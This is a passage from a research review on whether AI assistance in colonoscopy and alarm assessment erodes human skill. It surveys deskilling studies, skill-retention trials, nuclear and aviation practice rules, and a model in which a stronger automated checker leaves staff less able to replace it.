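Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in roughly the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. As part of a trial, the centres used the AI on some days and not on others, so the doctors still did some examinations unaided. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience. The researchers left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the AI arrived, to give the doctors time to get used to it.

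Before they began using AI, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations, or 28.4 percent. Afterwards, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 unaided examinations, or 22.4 percent. The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, so the true fall could be small or more than a third of the original rate.

The fall also varied a lot between centres. (The later rates here are worked out from the totals in the paper.)

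| Centre | Before AI | After AI, unaided | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% | −8.4 |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% | −0.8 |
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% | −12.1 |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% | −3.8 |

Adenoma detection rates fell most at the two centres where they had been highest. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that rates at the other two had less room to fall, but also that the high rates may have been partly luck and drifted back towards the average. The rate for the five women among the doctors fell from 37.5 to 22.4 percent. The rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2 to 22.4 percent, though the men's drop could easily be chance. If both groups had kept their earlier rates, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 40 more examinations, and the women account for roughly two thirds of that shortfall.

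### Did the patients change?

The detection rate depends on the patients as well as the doctor:

detection rate = share of patients with an adenoma × chance that the doctor finds at least one in such a patient

If half the patients had adenomas in both periods, the doctors' detection rate among patients who had them would have fallen from 57 to 45 percent. The result would be the same if the doctors' skill had not changed but the share of patients with adenomas had fallen from 50 to about 39 percent.

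The later patients were younger, with a median age of 59 rather than 62, and doctors found adenomas in 36 percent of patients aged 60 or over but only 15 percent of younger ones. However, more of the later patients were men, who have adenomas more often. When Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, the result changed little. They could not adjust for every difference, and the reason for the examination was unknown for 37 percent of patients.

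A bigger disturbance came on 1 January 2022, midway through the study, when Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme. The centres filled the spare capacity with patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, suggested that the heavier schedule might have tired the doctors or left them less time. The waiting-list patients may also have been less likely to have adenomas, though nobody has shown this.

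Budzyń and colleagues did not report withdrawal time, which is how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel as they withdrew the camera. They list this among their limitations, and Zhou (2025) also points it out in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. Shorter inspections would suggest that haste lowered the detection rate. If the inspections were as long as before, the patients, the doctors' attention or their skill would be likelier explanations.

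On days with AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of examinations, compared with 28.4 percent before they had any AI. The drop could be chance, but a rise was expected, because an earlier analysis of 20 randomised trials had found that AI raises the rate by about 8 points. Detection may have fallen both with and without AI because the patients were different, the workload was heavier, or the doctors had started searching less carefully all the time. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the earlier trials exaggerated the benefit of AI, because exposure to it had made doctors perform worse than usual in the unaided comparison group.

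Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, think real skill loss is hard to reconcile with the study's other outcomes, because neither the number of adenomas per examination nor the number of advanced adenomas, the ones most likely to become cancer, fell significantly. The first part of this objection is weak. Adenomas per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, about 20 percent, which is almost the same proportion as the fall in the detection rate. The drop was not statistically significant (p = 0.071) because the counts vary so much between patients. Advanced adenomas stayed level at about 0.06 per examination, but they tend to be larger, so doctors could still find them after starting to miss small ones.

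Another figure fits the skill-loss explanation less well. In patients with at least one adenoma, the doctors found an average of 1.91 before working with AI and 1.92 after. If they were overlooking more adenomas, they should also have found fewer in patients who had several. But the uncertainty is about 0.35 either way, enough to hide such a drop.

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) accepted the study's result in their letter, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, but did not think it a reason to retreat from AI. In a reply to this and other letters, Budzyń and two co-authors wrote that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses rather than provide definitive conclusions. They asked for rigorous trials to find out whether the effect is real.

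### Less skill or less effort

Even if the doctors did miss more adenomas, they may not have lost any skill. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that relying on AI makes doctors "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they work without it, and they told The Hospitalist that the fall in detection pointed to a "genuine change in behavior". Osmani doubted that such experienced doctors could lose skill in three months and wondered whether they had only changed their habits.

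Retention research supports his doubt. At Tatel's average rate, accuracy falls by about a quarter of a standard deviation after three months without regular practice, and these doctors never stopped practising. In the later period, they each did an average of 34 colonoscopies without AI and 39 with it, and they watched the whole video in both. Disuse alone therefore seems unlikely to explain why their detection rate fell by a fifth.

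Attention can change much faster than skill. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment by Troya's team in which people moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when AI was marking polyps, and a mammography experiment by Du-Crow's team in which physicians detected less when they expected computer support. *Computer-aided colonoscopy alert fatigue and its effect on adenoma detection*, an analysis of 1,700 colonoscopies at a Montreal hospital, found that detection with AI fell from 49.9 percent in a doctor's first three examinations of the day to 39.9 percent in later ones. Without AI, it stayed at around 40 percent all day. Doctors don't lose a skill within a day, so if the patients were similar, tiredness or inattention could explain the ten-point drop.

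Van de Sande and colleagues describe a slower process they call skill reallocation. When a tool reliably handles part of a task, doctors practise that part less and shift their attention to other work, such as exposing more of the bowel lining. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is off or wrong.

The detection rate also doesn't show whether doctors became less sensitive or more reluctant to act. It includes the adenomas they found but not the harmless spots they removed by mistake, so it can't be used to calculate d′. Doctors may have become less willing to remove a doubtful spot without a blue square to support their judgment. Bono found a similar reluctance among the analysts in his phishing experiment.

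A better test would have the same doctors review recorded examinations, with plenty of time and a reminder to search thoroughly. If their detection had fallen only because they were trying less hard, it should return to its old level at once.

### Detection after AI in Norway and Japan

The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when researchers measured their unaided work. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) studied what happens after AI is removed. Mori also co-wrote the Polish study. Thirteen doctors at three Norwegian clinics did 5,013 colonoscopies in three successive phases: before AI, with AI and after its removal. The researchers recorded how often the doctors found a polyp (an adenoma or other growth) of at least 5 millimetres, as estimated by the doctors themselves.

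| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced (more than 1,000 colonoscopies) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly better or worse after losing the AI than before getting it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may disappear once doctors no longer have AI. That would fit a change of habit better than a loss of skill.

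However, the study doesn't rule out a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, the 95 percent confidence interval extends to a fall of about five points, close to the Polish figure. AI had not improved their detection while they had it, and Pedersen and colleagues think some of them may have been averse to using it. Removing AI would have had little effect on the detection of doctors who never came to rely on it.

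The last phase was also long, averaging about 170 examinations per experienced doctor. If the doctors struggled with the first few and then recovered, their average detection rate would hardly show it. Relearning during a retention test causes the same problem.

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) covers doctors at one centre in Japan from January 2021 to December 2023. Half the examination rooms had AI, and the centre divided patients equally between rooms with and without it. The researchers matched 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it, and tracked the doctors over time using a running total of their results. Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25 percent of examinations before AI arrived maintained a higher rate in their unaided work. The others showed no significant change. The researchers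 concluded that unaided detection had not declined.

Three years is long enough for a loss of skill to appear, but also for doctors to improve for other reasons, as Pedersen and colleagues point out. The doctors worked both with and without AI throughout, so there was no comparison group to show how much they would have improved had they never used it, and ordinary learning could have hidden a small loss of skill.

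In *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, a letter about the Japanese study, Henry and East (2026) pointed out that the rate of invasive cancer was more than twice as high in the group examined without AI. They suggested that AI distracts doctors with trivial growths at the expense of dangerous ones. Okumura's team answered in *Reply to Henry and East* that the numbers were small, with 31 cancers found without AI and 16 with it. They added that the cancers averaged about two centimetres across, so AI was unlikely to affect whether doctors saw them. They thought unmeasured differences between the patients better explained the gap.

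The reply in this exchange gives cancer rates of 1.8 percent without AI and 0.7 percent with it, but 31 cases among 2,356 patients would be 1.3 percent. The percentages may be shares of all the growths found, in which case the AI group's figure would be lower partly because doctors using AI found more small growths. The reply also gives 4.6 and 3.0 percent for adenomas with severely abnormal cells, though the counts were nearly equal, at 79 and 72.

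Henry and East's argument is about what doctors overlook while the AI is on, so it is not evidence that they got worse at working without it. Okumura's team even suggested that doctors had learned from the AI and applied what they learned in their unaided work.

### Better results with AI available

The largest recent study, from the US Veterans Health Administration, covers more than 334,000 colonoscopies. According to *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026), the detection rate rose from 50.7 to 54.9 percent at 42 facilities that received AI and fell from 51.8 to 51.1 percent at 97 that did not.

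This is good evidence that detection improves when doctors have AI available. But Calafiore reports no separate rate for examinations with the AI switched off, so the figures don't show whether unaided skill changed. A doctor's own ability could fall even as detection with AI improves. An editorial published with the study warned that AI might hide trainees' lack of skill until they had to work without it.

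The evidence on trainees is mixed. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) concluded in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that training with AI improved the quality of doctors' later colonoscopies, but they studied only six doctors. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes a randomised trial by the AI company Anthropic in which 52 software engineers did a coding task. Those who used an AI assistant averaged 50 percent on a quiz about what they had learned, compared with 67 percent for the others. That result fits Bainbridge's worry about successors who never acquire the manual skill.

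There is even less research on other kinds of medical image. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, found direct evidence on skill retention after AI use in only one study, the Polish one. Du-Crow's mammography experiment tested the effect of expecting computer support, not of using it for months.

### From colonoscopy to alarm assessment

The most important difference between alarm operators and endoscopists is how much practice they keep. An endoscopist with AI still views every image, and the Polish doctors did 47 percent of their later examinations without any AI. An operator gets far less practice when a classifier clears 95 percent of alarms before the operator sees them. Real skill decay is therefore more likely in alarm stations, and the colonoscopy studies could easily underestimate it.

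Software that takes over whole tasks is a closer match to classifiers that handle most alarms. Scientific American also describes a 2018 study in which Tapani Rinta-Kahila's team looked at accountants who had used an automated system for more than a decade. When the accountants lost the system, they found they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. But they had used it for much longer than three months, and the article doesn't report how quickly they forgot.

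Doctors also often find what they are looking for. They found adenomas in about a quarter of the Polish examinations and half of those in the Veterans study, and a laboratory can confirm whether a growth they removed was an adenoma. Alarm operators rarely see a real threat or get confirmation of their assessments, so even a doctor who relies heavily on AI gets far more practice at recognising the target than an operator does.

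Doctors and alarm operators also use different skills. An adenoma can appear anywhere in the colonoscopy video, so much of the doctor's job is to keep searching. An alarm operator already knows from the sensor which zone to check, so she depends less on visual search and more on knowing how that zone normally behaves. The colonoscopy studies did not test that kind of knowledge.

The Polish and Japanese arrangements are still useful because they resemble a manual-assessment rotation. Doctors in both countries regularly worked without AI, yet unaided detection fell in Poland and held steady in Japan. If the Polish fall was real and came from reduced effort, working regularly without AI did not keep the doctors searching as carefully as before. An operator on a manual shift could likewise assess every alarm without much thought.

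## Trials of drills, repeated tests and turns at manual work

The Polish and Japanese doctors worked without AI on some days because of a trial or the room they were in, not to preserve their skills. Other researchers have tested practice meant to preserve skills, including short tests, repeated drills, mental rehearsal and brief turns at manual control. Their participants were mostly students and trainees, not alarm operators.

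### Twenty X-rays every two months

*The effect of testing and feedback on the forgetting curves* reports the trial whose task is most like alarm assessment, in which medical trainees learned to read elbow X-rays. Boutis, Pecaric and colleagues (2019) had 106 trainees work through 80 cases and then take a test of 20 more. They randomly assigned the trainees to four groups for the following year.

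| Trainees | Tests over the year | Tests with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | One, at month 12 | – |
| 22 | 20 cases every two months | None |
| 22 | 20 cases every two months | Month 6 |
| 20 | 20 cases every two months | Months 2, 6 and 10 |

By month 12, trainees who were not tested during the year had lost 8.1 percent relative to the others. The three groups with regular tests showed no significant loss (their scores rose by 0.8 percent). These groups did not differ significantly from one another, so feedback made no measurable difference.

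This is encouraging because the regularly tested trainees had judged only 100 extra cases before the final test. At one minute per recorded alarm, the same schedule would take an alarm operator 20 minutes every two months.

Boutis and colleagues tried only one interval and one number of cases, so their trial doesn't show whether trainees would have done as well with a test every four months, or with ten cases instead of 20. A site that copied the schedule would be using one that worked for elbow X-rays, without knowing whether its operators needed more or less testing.

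The result for feedback is also weaker than it looks. Two of the groups, each with about 20 people, received feedback, and one of them received it only once, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The trainees had also learned the skill recently, whereas an operator who has come to believe that every low shape at the north fence is a fox could repeat that mistake in test after test if nobody told her the answers.

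Drills can give an operator practice that her normal work with a classifier may lack. In the earlier example, she still assesses 75 alarms a month, or 150 in the time the trainees judged 20 X-rays. Those 150 would almost never include an alarm caused by an intruder, and might not include any caused by rain, but a trainer can put both kinds into a set of 20.

Some trainees also needed practice more than others. Their initial scores and how quickly they improved during training predicted how much skill they retained. Boutis and colleagues suggest using such results to schedule refreshers, so operators at a site might not all need them at the same interval.

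### When to give the first test

A test may help more once people have had time to forget. *The timing of testing influences skill retention after basic life support training* (Kovács, Jenei and colleagues, 2019) compared 464 Hungarian medical students who had taken the same resuscitation course. One group had no exam, another had an exam straight after the course, and a third had one three months later.

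Two months after the course, the students without an exam scored an average of 7.6 out of 10, and those who had taken one at the end of the course scored 7.3, so an exam at that point seemed to add nothing. The students with the later exam scored 9.1, although their final assessment came five months after the course.

The comparison is not entirely fair to the earlier exam. Kovács and colleagues assigned students by course date rather than at random, and the third group knew for three months that an exam was coming. The researchers asked them not to practise but could not be sure they hadn't. Resuscitation also depends more on physical technique than alarm assessment does. Still, a site has little reason to assume that a good score on the last day of training protects against forgetting.

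### Practice, tests and mental rehearsal

Annette Kluge and Barbara Frank, psychologists at Ruhr University Bochum, have compared several kinds of refresher using a simulated waste-water plant. Participants learn to start up the plant by setting valves and heaters in the right order and at the right time. Operators of a real plant may go a long time between start-ups.

Kluge and Frank's *Counteracting skill decay* (2014) reports two experiments with 68 people each. Each group had about 22 people, according to Kluge's slide presentation *Cognitive Readiness* (2016). All groups except the controls took a refresher one week after training, and the final test came a week after that.

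In one experiment, people either practised the plant's start-up procedure again or demonstrated it under test conditions. Both refreshers preserved the skill, though the demonstration took more mental effort. In the other experiment, people either rehearsed the steps without running the plant or answered questions about them. They retained their knowledge of the procedure but became moderately worse at carrying it out.

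A written quiz could mislead an alarm station in the same way. An operator might correctly answer that wind can set off both fence and buried sensors, then fail to recognise that pattern among twenty alarms on her screen.

Frank and Kluge (2018), in *Is there one best way to support skill retention?*, ran a larger comparison with 240 engineering students and included 226 in the analysis. Some students learned a fixed series of steps. Others had to choose their later steps based on plant temperatures, or control two processes at once. The table shows the average percentage of possible mistakes students made in the final test.

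| Task | Practice | Skill test | Rehearsal without the plant | No refresher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed steps | 26% | 39% | 42% | 53% |
| Steps that depend on conditions | 35% | 60% | 60% | 67% |
| Two processes at once | 35% | 48% | 43% | 64% |

Choosing steps according to conditions is the task most like alarm assessment, because students had to interpret the situation before acting. On that task, practice led to far fewer mistakes than a skill test, and the skill test was little better than no refresher. However, the amount of purified gas students produced did not differ significantly between practice and the skill test.

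The comparison also mixes the type of refresher with the amount. Students in the practice groups started the plant four times and could consult the manual, while those taking the skill test started it once without help. Practice might have looked less effective if everyone had made the same number of attempts.

Even the students who practised made more mistakes than at the end of training, when group averages ranged from 13 to 24 percent. Some of that increase comes from the scoring, because Frank and Kluge compared each student's best training attempt with the first attempt at the final test.

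Tests seem to have worked better for the X-rays than for the plant. One reason may be that the trainees judged 20 cases at a time, while the students started the plant only once. Colleagues also suggested to Frank and Kluge that tests are better at preserving knowledge of static material than skill at a changing task. Judging a recorded clip of one alarm is more like reading an X-ray, while handling a storm that sets off 40 sensors is more like starting the plant. Short tests might therefore be enough for single alarms, but operators would need longer practice at the console for storms.

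Everyone in these experiments was a beginner, and the whole study took weeks, not months.

### Routine work and small refreshers

Kluge's slides describe another experiment, in which some participants ran the simulated plant under routine conditions between training and the final test. They used the same screens but never needed the start-up procedure. Kluge concluded that normal operation alone does not keep people ready for unusual tasks. Similarly, handling other alarms might not keep operators ready to assess ice alarms if a classifier clears all the ice alarms.

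*Factors Influencing Attenuating Skill Decay in High-Risk Industries* (2022), a review of 58 studies, concluded that even minor refreshers reduce the loss of complex cognitive skills. It also found that training equipment did not have to look exactly like the real equipment, as long as it required the same thinking. An alarm station could therefore run many of its drills on an ordinary computer, provided operators had the weather, nearby alarms and video they would consult during a real assessment.

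Watching someone else do the task may be less useful than doing it. In one study in the review, people watched videos of effective and ineffective performance during a break from practice. The videos did not reduce their loss of skill, but did help them deal with a new situation.

Recent work in the chemical industry supports the same conclusion. In *What should I do now?*, Vogel, Conein and colleagues (2025) used virtual reality to refresh the emergency skills of 24 trainee technicians. The trainees made fewer errors and responded faster. A separate exercise with 45 people, spread over three sessions at work, increased their use of teamwork skills. Both studies were small, and neither took people off an AI system at regular intervals.

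### Ten minutes of manual control

People can also take back the automated task for a while. *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) tested this in a flight simulation with three half-hour sessions. Participants did the tracking and fuel management themselves while automation handled the engine readings, and they had to notice when the automation failed.

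One group took over the engine task from the automation for ten minutes in the middle of the second session. In another group, people took it over only if they had been monitoring the automation poorly. Both arrangements improved monitoring.

The experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues suggests that a short manual turn can help an operator pay attention, which might make her more likely to notice when a classifier starts labelling every alarm "wind". But participants spent only 90 minutes in the simulator, so the experiment can't show whether such turns prevent a skill from fading over months. Failures in an experiment also have to be common enough to measure, whereas an operator might monitor a classifier for weeks without seeing it make an important mistake.

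A site could save time by giving manual turns only to people who monitor badly, but it would need a way to identify them. Their performance on live alarms won't show this if the site rarely learns what caused the alarms. Testing people on recorded cases with known answers would be more useful.

### Emergencies that do not follow the script

Drills can also fail to prepare people for unexpected events. In 2013, Stephen Casner and two airline pilots, Richard Geven and Kent Williams, reported in *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* that airline pilots handled emergencies well when they unfolded as in training, but badly when versions of the same emergencies came unexpectedly. A 2015 news release about the study, *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?*, links it to fatal crashes in which pilots had not applied skills they had learned.

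A predictable drill gives pilots practice at responding to a problem but little practice at recognising it. If a pilot knows an engine is about to fail, she doesn't have to work out why the aircraft is behaving strangely. The unexpected versions may also have been harder in other ways, or the surprise itself may have slowed pilots down. Even so, the result is a good reason not to judge readiness by performance in a familiar exercise.

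The problem is more serious for alarm assessment, because recognising the cause is most of the job. If a site tested its operators on the first Tuesday of each month by sending someone over the north fence at ten in the morning, the operators would soon catch every test intruder. They might still miss a person crawling along the east fence in the rain at four in the morning, or someone who sets off a distant sensor as a decoy.

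Intrusion drills need to vary in place, time, weather and method, and operators should not know when one is coming. Drills should also include harmless events that look suspicious, such as an authorised contractor walking towards a building at night, so that operators have to tell them from intrusions. Simulator research with airline pilots supports this variety. Pilots who practised failures in unpredictable ways coped better with a new emergency than pilots who rehearsed them in a fixed way, at least when the test followed soon after practice.

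Someone in charge of the response has to know about an unannounced drill and be able to stop it, because guards may be armed. The operator can still get an ordinary-looking alarm without warning.

### Four remedies for alarm operators

The trials don't directly compare remedies for an alarm station, so the comparison below relies partly on reasoning from other jobs. The four remedies exercise different parts of the skill, so one can't replace another.

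| Remedy | What operators practise | Main cost | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual shifts | Knowing what is normal and following many alarms over time | Much more work during the shift | Better monitoring in Parasuraman and colleagues' experiment, but mixed results in colonoscopy |
| Random samples of cleared alarms, judged blind | Recognising the causes that the classifier usually clears | A few minutes a shift, plus time to check disagreements | Slower loss of accuracy with occasional practice in *Procedural skill retention and decay* |
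| Recorded cases with feedback | Telling intrusions from harmless causes | Building and updating a collection | No significant loss with regular tests in Boutis and colleagues' trial |
| Staged intrusions | Recognising an unexpected intruder and starting the response | Staff, planning and safety precautions | Casner, Geven and Williams's results with unexpected emergencies |

In the earlier example, one manual shift would give an operator 100 alarms, more than she normally assesses in a month with the classifier. It would also give her the best practice at keeping track of a whole night, because she sees each gust and animal as it happens. But the shift will almost certainly contain no intruder, and long runs of harmless alarms may make her more inclined to dismiss the next one. Whether she learns anything also depends on the night. She might see a single fox on one shift and too many rain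 alarms to examine properly on another.

Blind samples take far less time. The software could give an operator two or three cleared alarms a shift without showing its labels, which would add roughly 30 to 45 judgements a month. Unlike old recordings, the samples would reflect recent changes at the site. They would also help the site check the classifier, since the operator might notice that it had labelled a contractor as a deer.

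A random sample would miss many unusual causes, however. If ice causes one cleared alarm in a hundred, a sample of 20 has an 82 percent chance of containing no ice alarms. The site could instead choose more alarms from rare causes and difficult weather, though it would have to rely on the classifier's labels to find them.

The operator must also not know that the classifier has cleared the alarms in her sample, or she could answer "harmless" every time without looking and nearly always be right. Mixing in recorded intrusions, or inserting artificial threats into the live display, would prevent this. The site should not mark her answers only against the classifier's labels, because that would teach her to copy its mistakes. When she and the classifier disagree, someone needs to examine longer video or other evidence before giving her feedback.

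Recorded cases avoid much of this trouble because trainers can choose cases whose causes they know. They can mix video of staged intrusions with video of animals and weather at the same fence, and decide how many of each to include. The recordings need to include the minutes before the alarm and data from neighbouring sensors, or operators will practise judging a picture without the information they use at work. Trainers also have to replace old cases because the site changes and operators remember the answers or share them.

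Staged intrusions are the most realistic way to practise for a real attack, but a site can't run enough of them to teach operators how every fence normally behaves. These drills also involve guards and supervisors, whose coordination can determine whether a correct assessment leads to a good response. The review of 58 studies found no research on refreshers for whole teams doing complex cognitive tasks, so the case for practising together rests mostly on common sense. Some drills should hide the classifier's output from operators.

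If a site could afford only one remedy, recorded cases with feedback would probably be the best choice. They have the most direct evidence and are the cheapest way to give operators repeated practice with intrusions. Blind samples would be a useful addition because they keep operators familiar with current conditions at the site. Manual shifts and staged intrusions are harder to run often, but they exercise skills that short sets of cases leave out.

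### Manual shifts with the classifier still running

One objection to manual shifts is that they weaken protection while they last. An out-of-practice operator has to judge 100 alarms instead of five, and a real intruder may arrive during that shift. A security manager could reasonably refuse to switch off a working classifier for training.

During turns at manual work, the classifier can keep running while the operator judges alarms without seeing its results. This lets her practice while the site keeps a second check on the alarms. If she closes an alarm that the classifier would have passed on as a possible threat, the software can record her answer and then immediately prompt her or a colleague to look again.

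US power reactors have another option because they must staff two alarm stations. An operator at one could judge every alarm blind while the other station used the classifier as usual, and either could call out the guards. In the earlier example, a site detected 74 percent of intruders with a classifier that passed on 98 percent of intrusions and an operator who recognised 80 percent of those. Suppose the blind operator is out of practice and recognises only 60 percent. If she catches no intruders that the other station would miss, detection stays at 74 percent. If the two stations' mistakes are unrelated, it rises to

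0.95 × [1 − (1 − 0.98 × 0.80) × (1 − 0.60)] = 87 percent

The true figure would probably be in between, because an intruder hidden by heavy rain is hard for both stations to recognise. The comparison would also be less favourable at a site where both stations normally assess every alarm, since the site's detection rate would already be higher than 74 percent.

Under this arrangement, the blind operator may send guards to more harmless alarms, and a second look takes time that the site may not have during an attack. She may also take less care because she knows that the software or a colleague will catch her mistakes. The site should therefore score her answer before any correction and discuss the mistakes with her afterwards. When alarms arrive too quickly for her to examine them, the site can end the manual turn and save the recordings for later practice.

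## Setting a practice requirement and testing whether it works

A site that runs drills or manual turns still has to decide how much practice its operators need. For reactor operators and airline pilots, regulators have largely answered this by requiring a minimum number of shifts or landings. These counts are easy to check, but they don't show whether someone can still do the job.

### Counting shifts and landings

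US reactor operators must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each calendar quarter to keep their licences active, according to the rule on eCFR. An operator who falls short must complete at least 40 hours of shift work under a licensed colleague before returning. Operators also take written exams and an annual operating test. In the operating test, they must show they can carry out a comprehensive sample of the actions their job demands, according to the legal reference site FindLaw.

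*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) summarises the equivalent rule for US airline pilots, who must have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft in the past 90 days.

The US minimum of three landings in 90 days is low. The long-haul first officers in Haslbeck and Hoermann's study averaged about seven in that period, and long-haul pilots still flew less precisely than short-haul pilots, though perhaps partly because of their aircraft. A pilot could exceed the minimum and still fly much less precisely than colleagues who land more often.

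Counting shifts would work even less well for alarm operators. An operator who works seven shifts of 100 alarms each makes 700 judgements a quarter without a classifier, but only 35 if a classifier clears 95 percent of the alarms before she sees them. She meets the requirement either way. A practice rule for alarm stations should therefore count the alarms an operator judges without seeing the classifier's classification, not her hours at the console.

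Someone also has to record the practice. In January 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) encouraged airlines to include more manual flying in training and on ordinary flights. It cited an increase in manual handling errors and warned that continuous use of automation does not reinforce manual skills. A working group of government and industry experts made a similar recommendation later that year.

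Gan and Gan report that the Transportation Department's Inspector General audited the FAA's oversight in 2016 and concluded that the FAA had no system for making sure pilots kept up their manual flying skills while relying on automation. The FAA had asked for more practice three years earlier, but it was poorly placed to determine how often pilots flew manually. Alarm stations could avoid this problem fairly easily, because their software can log every alarm an operator judges blind.

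### Rules for alarm station operators

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission sets training rules for nuclear security staff in Appendix B to Part 73 of its regulations. At power reactors, alarm station operators must complete at least 40 hours of on-the-job training before they start. They must also score at least 80 percent on a written exam and show in practice that they can do their tasks. They must requalify every year, but only armed staff have to retake a written exam annually. Operators also take part in at least one tactical drill a quarter and one exercise a year against a mock attacking force.

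Sites may complete an annual requirement up to three months before or after its scheduled date, so an operator who requalifies early one year and late the next can go up to 18 months between tests.

Other nuclear sites that come under Appendix B follow separate rules. Their training plans must consider 100 topics, including assessing alarms and operating the security system after a component fails. Their security staff requalify at least every 12 months.

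Neither set of rules requires operators to assess alarms without a classifier. A classifier crash would presumably count as a component failure, but a site could cover that topic by teaching operators how to restart the software. The power reactor rules also require training to simulate working conditions as closely as practicable, and a site that normally uses a classifier could take this as a reason to leave it on. A site can still put an unaided test in its training plan, which the NRC must approve.

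The compulsory drills are also too few to measure anyone's ability. Four drills and an exercise give an operator about five staged attacks a year, so she would need 20 years to face 100. She may also know in advance that some of the attacks are coming.

The Energy Department, which owns sites such as Y-12, has its own guidance in *Analysis and Evaluation of the Operability and Reliability of the Intrusion Detection* (2016). This technical standard sets no requirements by itself, but describes how sites can carry out an analysis that departmental order 473.3A calls for. Analysts rate the alarm system and its operators separately, on scales from 1 to 5. One of the operator ratings comes from performance tests, which should closely resemble real work, have a clear pass or fail result and include no re-teaching. A team separate from the trainers should run the tests.

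That advice also suits a test of unaided skill, but the description of performance tests doesn't include hiding automated verdicts. A site's ratings could therefore rise after it installs a classifier, even as its operators get worse at assessing alarms. For outdoor alarms, for example, the top rating goes to a system with only one alarm every 48 hours, and a classifier that clears alarms without an operator seeing them would help a site get that rating.

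The Department of Energy standard has a category for sites with a good system and weak operators, where "the system is heavily responsible for the success of operation and detection." But a site with a classifier would find out that it belonged in this category only by testing its operators without the classifier.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a rule proposed in June, would move physical security rules, including those on training, away from detailed instructions and towards performance-based criteria. Public comment closed on 27 July, and no final rule appears to have followed by early October. The regulator has already taken a step in this direction for reactor operators. Its new rules for advanced reactors, issued in March 2026, require requalification exams to be "valid and reliable", according to eCFR, and the regulator must approve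 the exam programme before a plant uses it. If it requires the same of alarm stations, they will need a test that measures alarm assessment.

### Why a better checker can leave weaker staff

Bainbridge argued that better automation leaves operators with less practice. Gan and Gan model a version of her argument mathematically. In their model, an organisation uses an automated checker to help find errors and decides how much practice and training to pay for. For security alarms, the checker corresponds to the classifier and the errors to intruders.

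The model measures everything on the scale of d′ squared, because independent sources of evidence add up on that scale:

d′² = baseline + human skill + checker

The baseline, 0.25, is what people could do without training for the task. Staff may wrongly flag 5 percent of harmless cases, and the detection rate then follows from

z(detection rate) = d′ − 1.645

where 1.645 is the position on the bell curve that leaves 5 percent above it.

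Extra skill adds less when the total is already high. The table applies these two formulas to staff whose skill rises from 2 to 3, without a checker and with the weakest and strongest of the model's three checkers, which contribute 2.25 and 16.

| Checker | Detection with skill of 2 | Detection with skill of 3 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.2% | 56.3% | About 12 |
| Weakest | 68.3% | 75.8% | About 7.5 |
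| Strongest | 99.6% | 99.7% | About 0.1 |

The same improvement in skill catches about 12 more errors in every 100 when there is no checker, but only about one more in every 800 when the strongest checker is working. An organisation will see little benefit from the extra skill in its everyday results.

In the model, the organisation's staff lose 15 percent of their skill each period. The organisation can restore that skill through training or by having people do some routine work by hand, and both cost money. It chooses the mix that minimises the total cost of practice, training and missed errors over time, allowing for the chance that the checker will fail. With a better checker, some of that practice no longer prevents enough errors to justify its cost, so the organisation cuts it, even though it foresees the loss of skill and bears the full cost of every missed error.

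Gan and Gan then simulate what happens when the checker fails after working for a long time.

| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Detection while it works | Detection when it first fails | One period later | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 75.6% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 56.7% | 74.6% |
| Strongest | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 36.2% | 71.5% |

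Moving from the weakest to the strongest checker raises detection from 86.8 to 99.3 percent while the checker works, but lowers it from 75.0 to 21.5 percent when the checker first fails. Staff are then not much better than untrained people, who would catch 12.6 percent. The organisation starts rebuilding at once, and after ten periods the gap has shrunk to about six points.

These results come from a model in which Gan and Gan chose the costs, the rate of skill loss and the frequency of failures for illustration, rather than estimating them from any workplace. The simulation shows that a sensible organisation could end up with staff who can't replace its checker. It is not evidence that alarm operators would detect 21.5 percent of intruders, or that their skill would fall by any particular amount.

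### How well the model fits an alarm station

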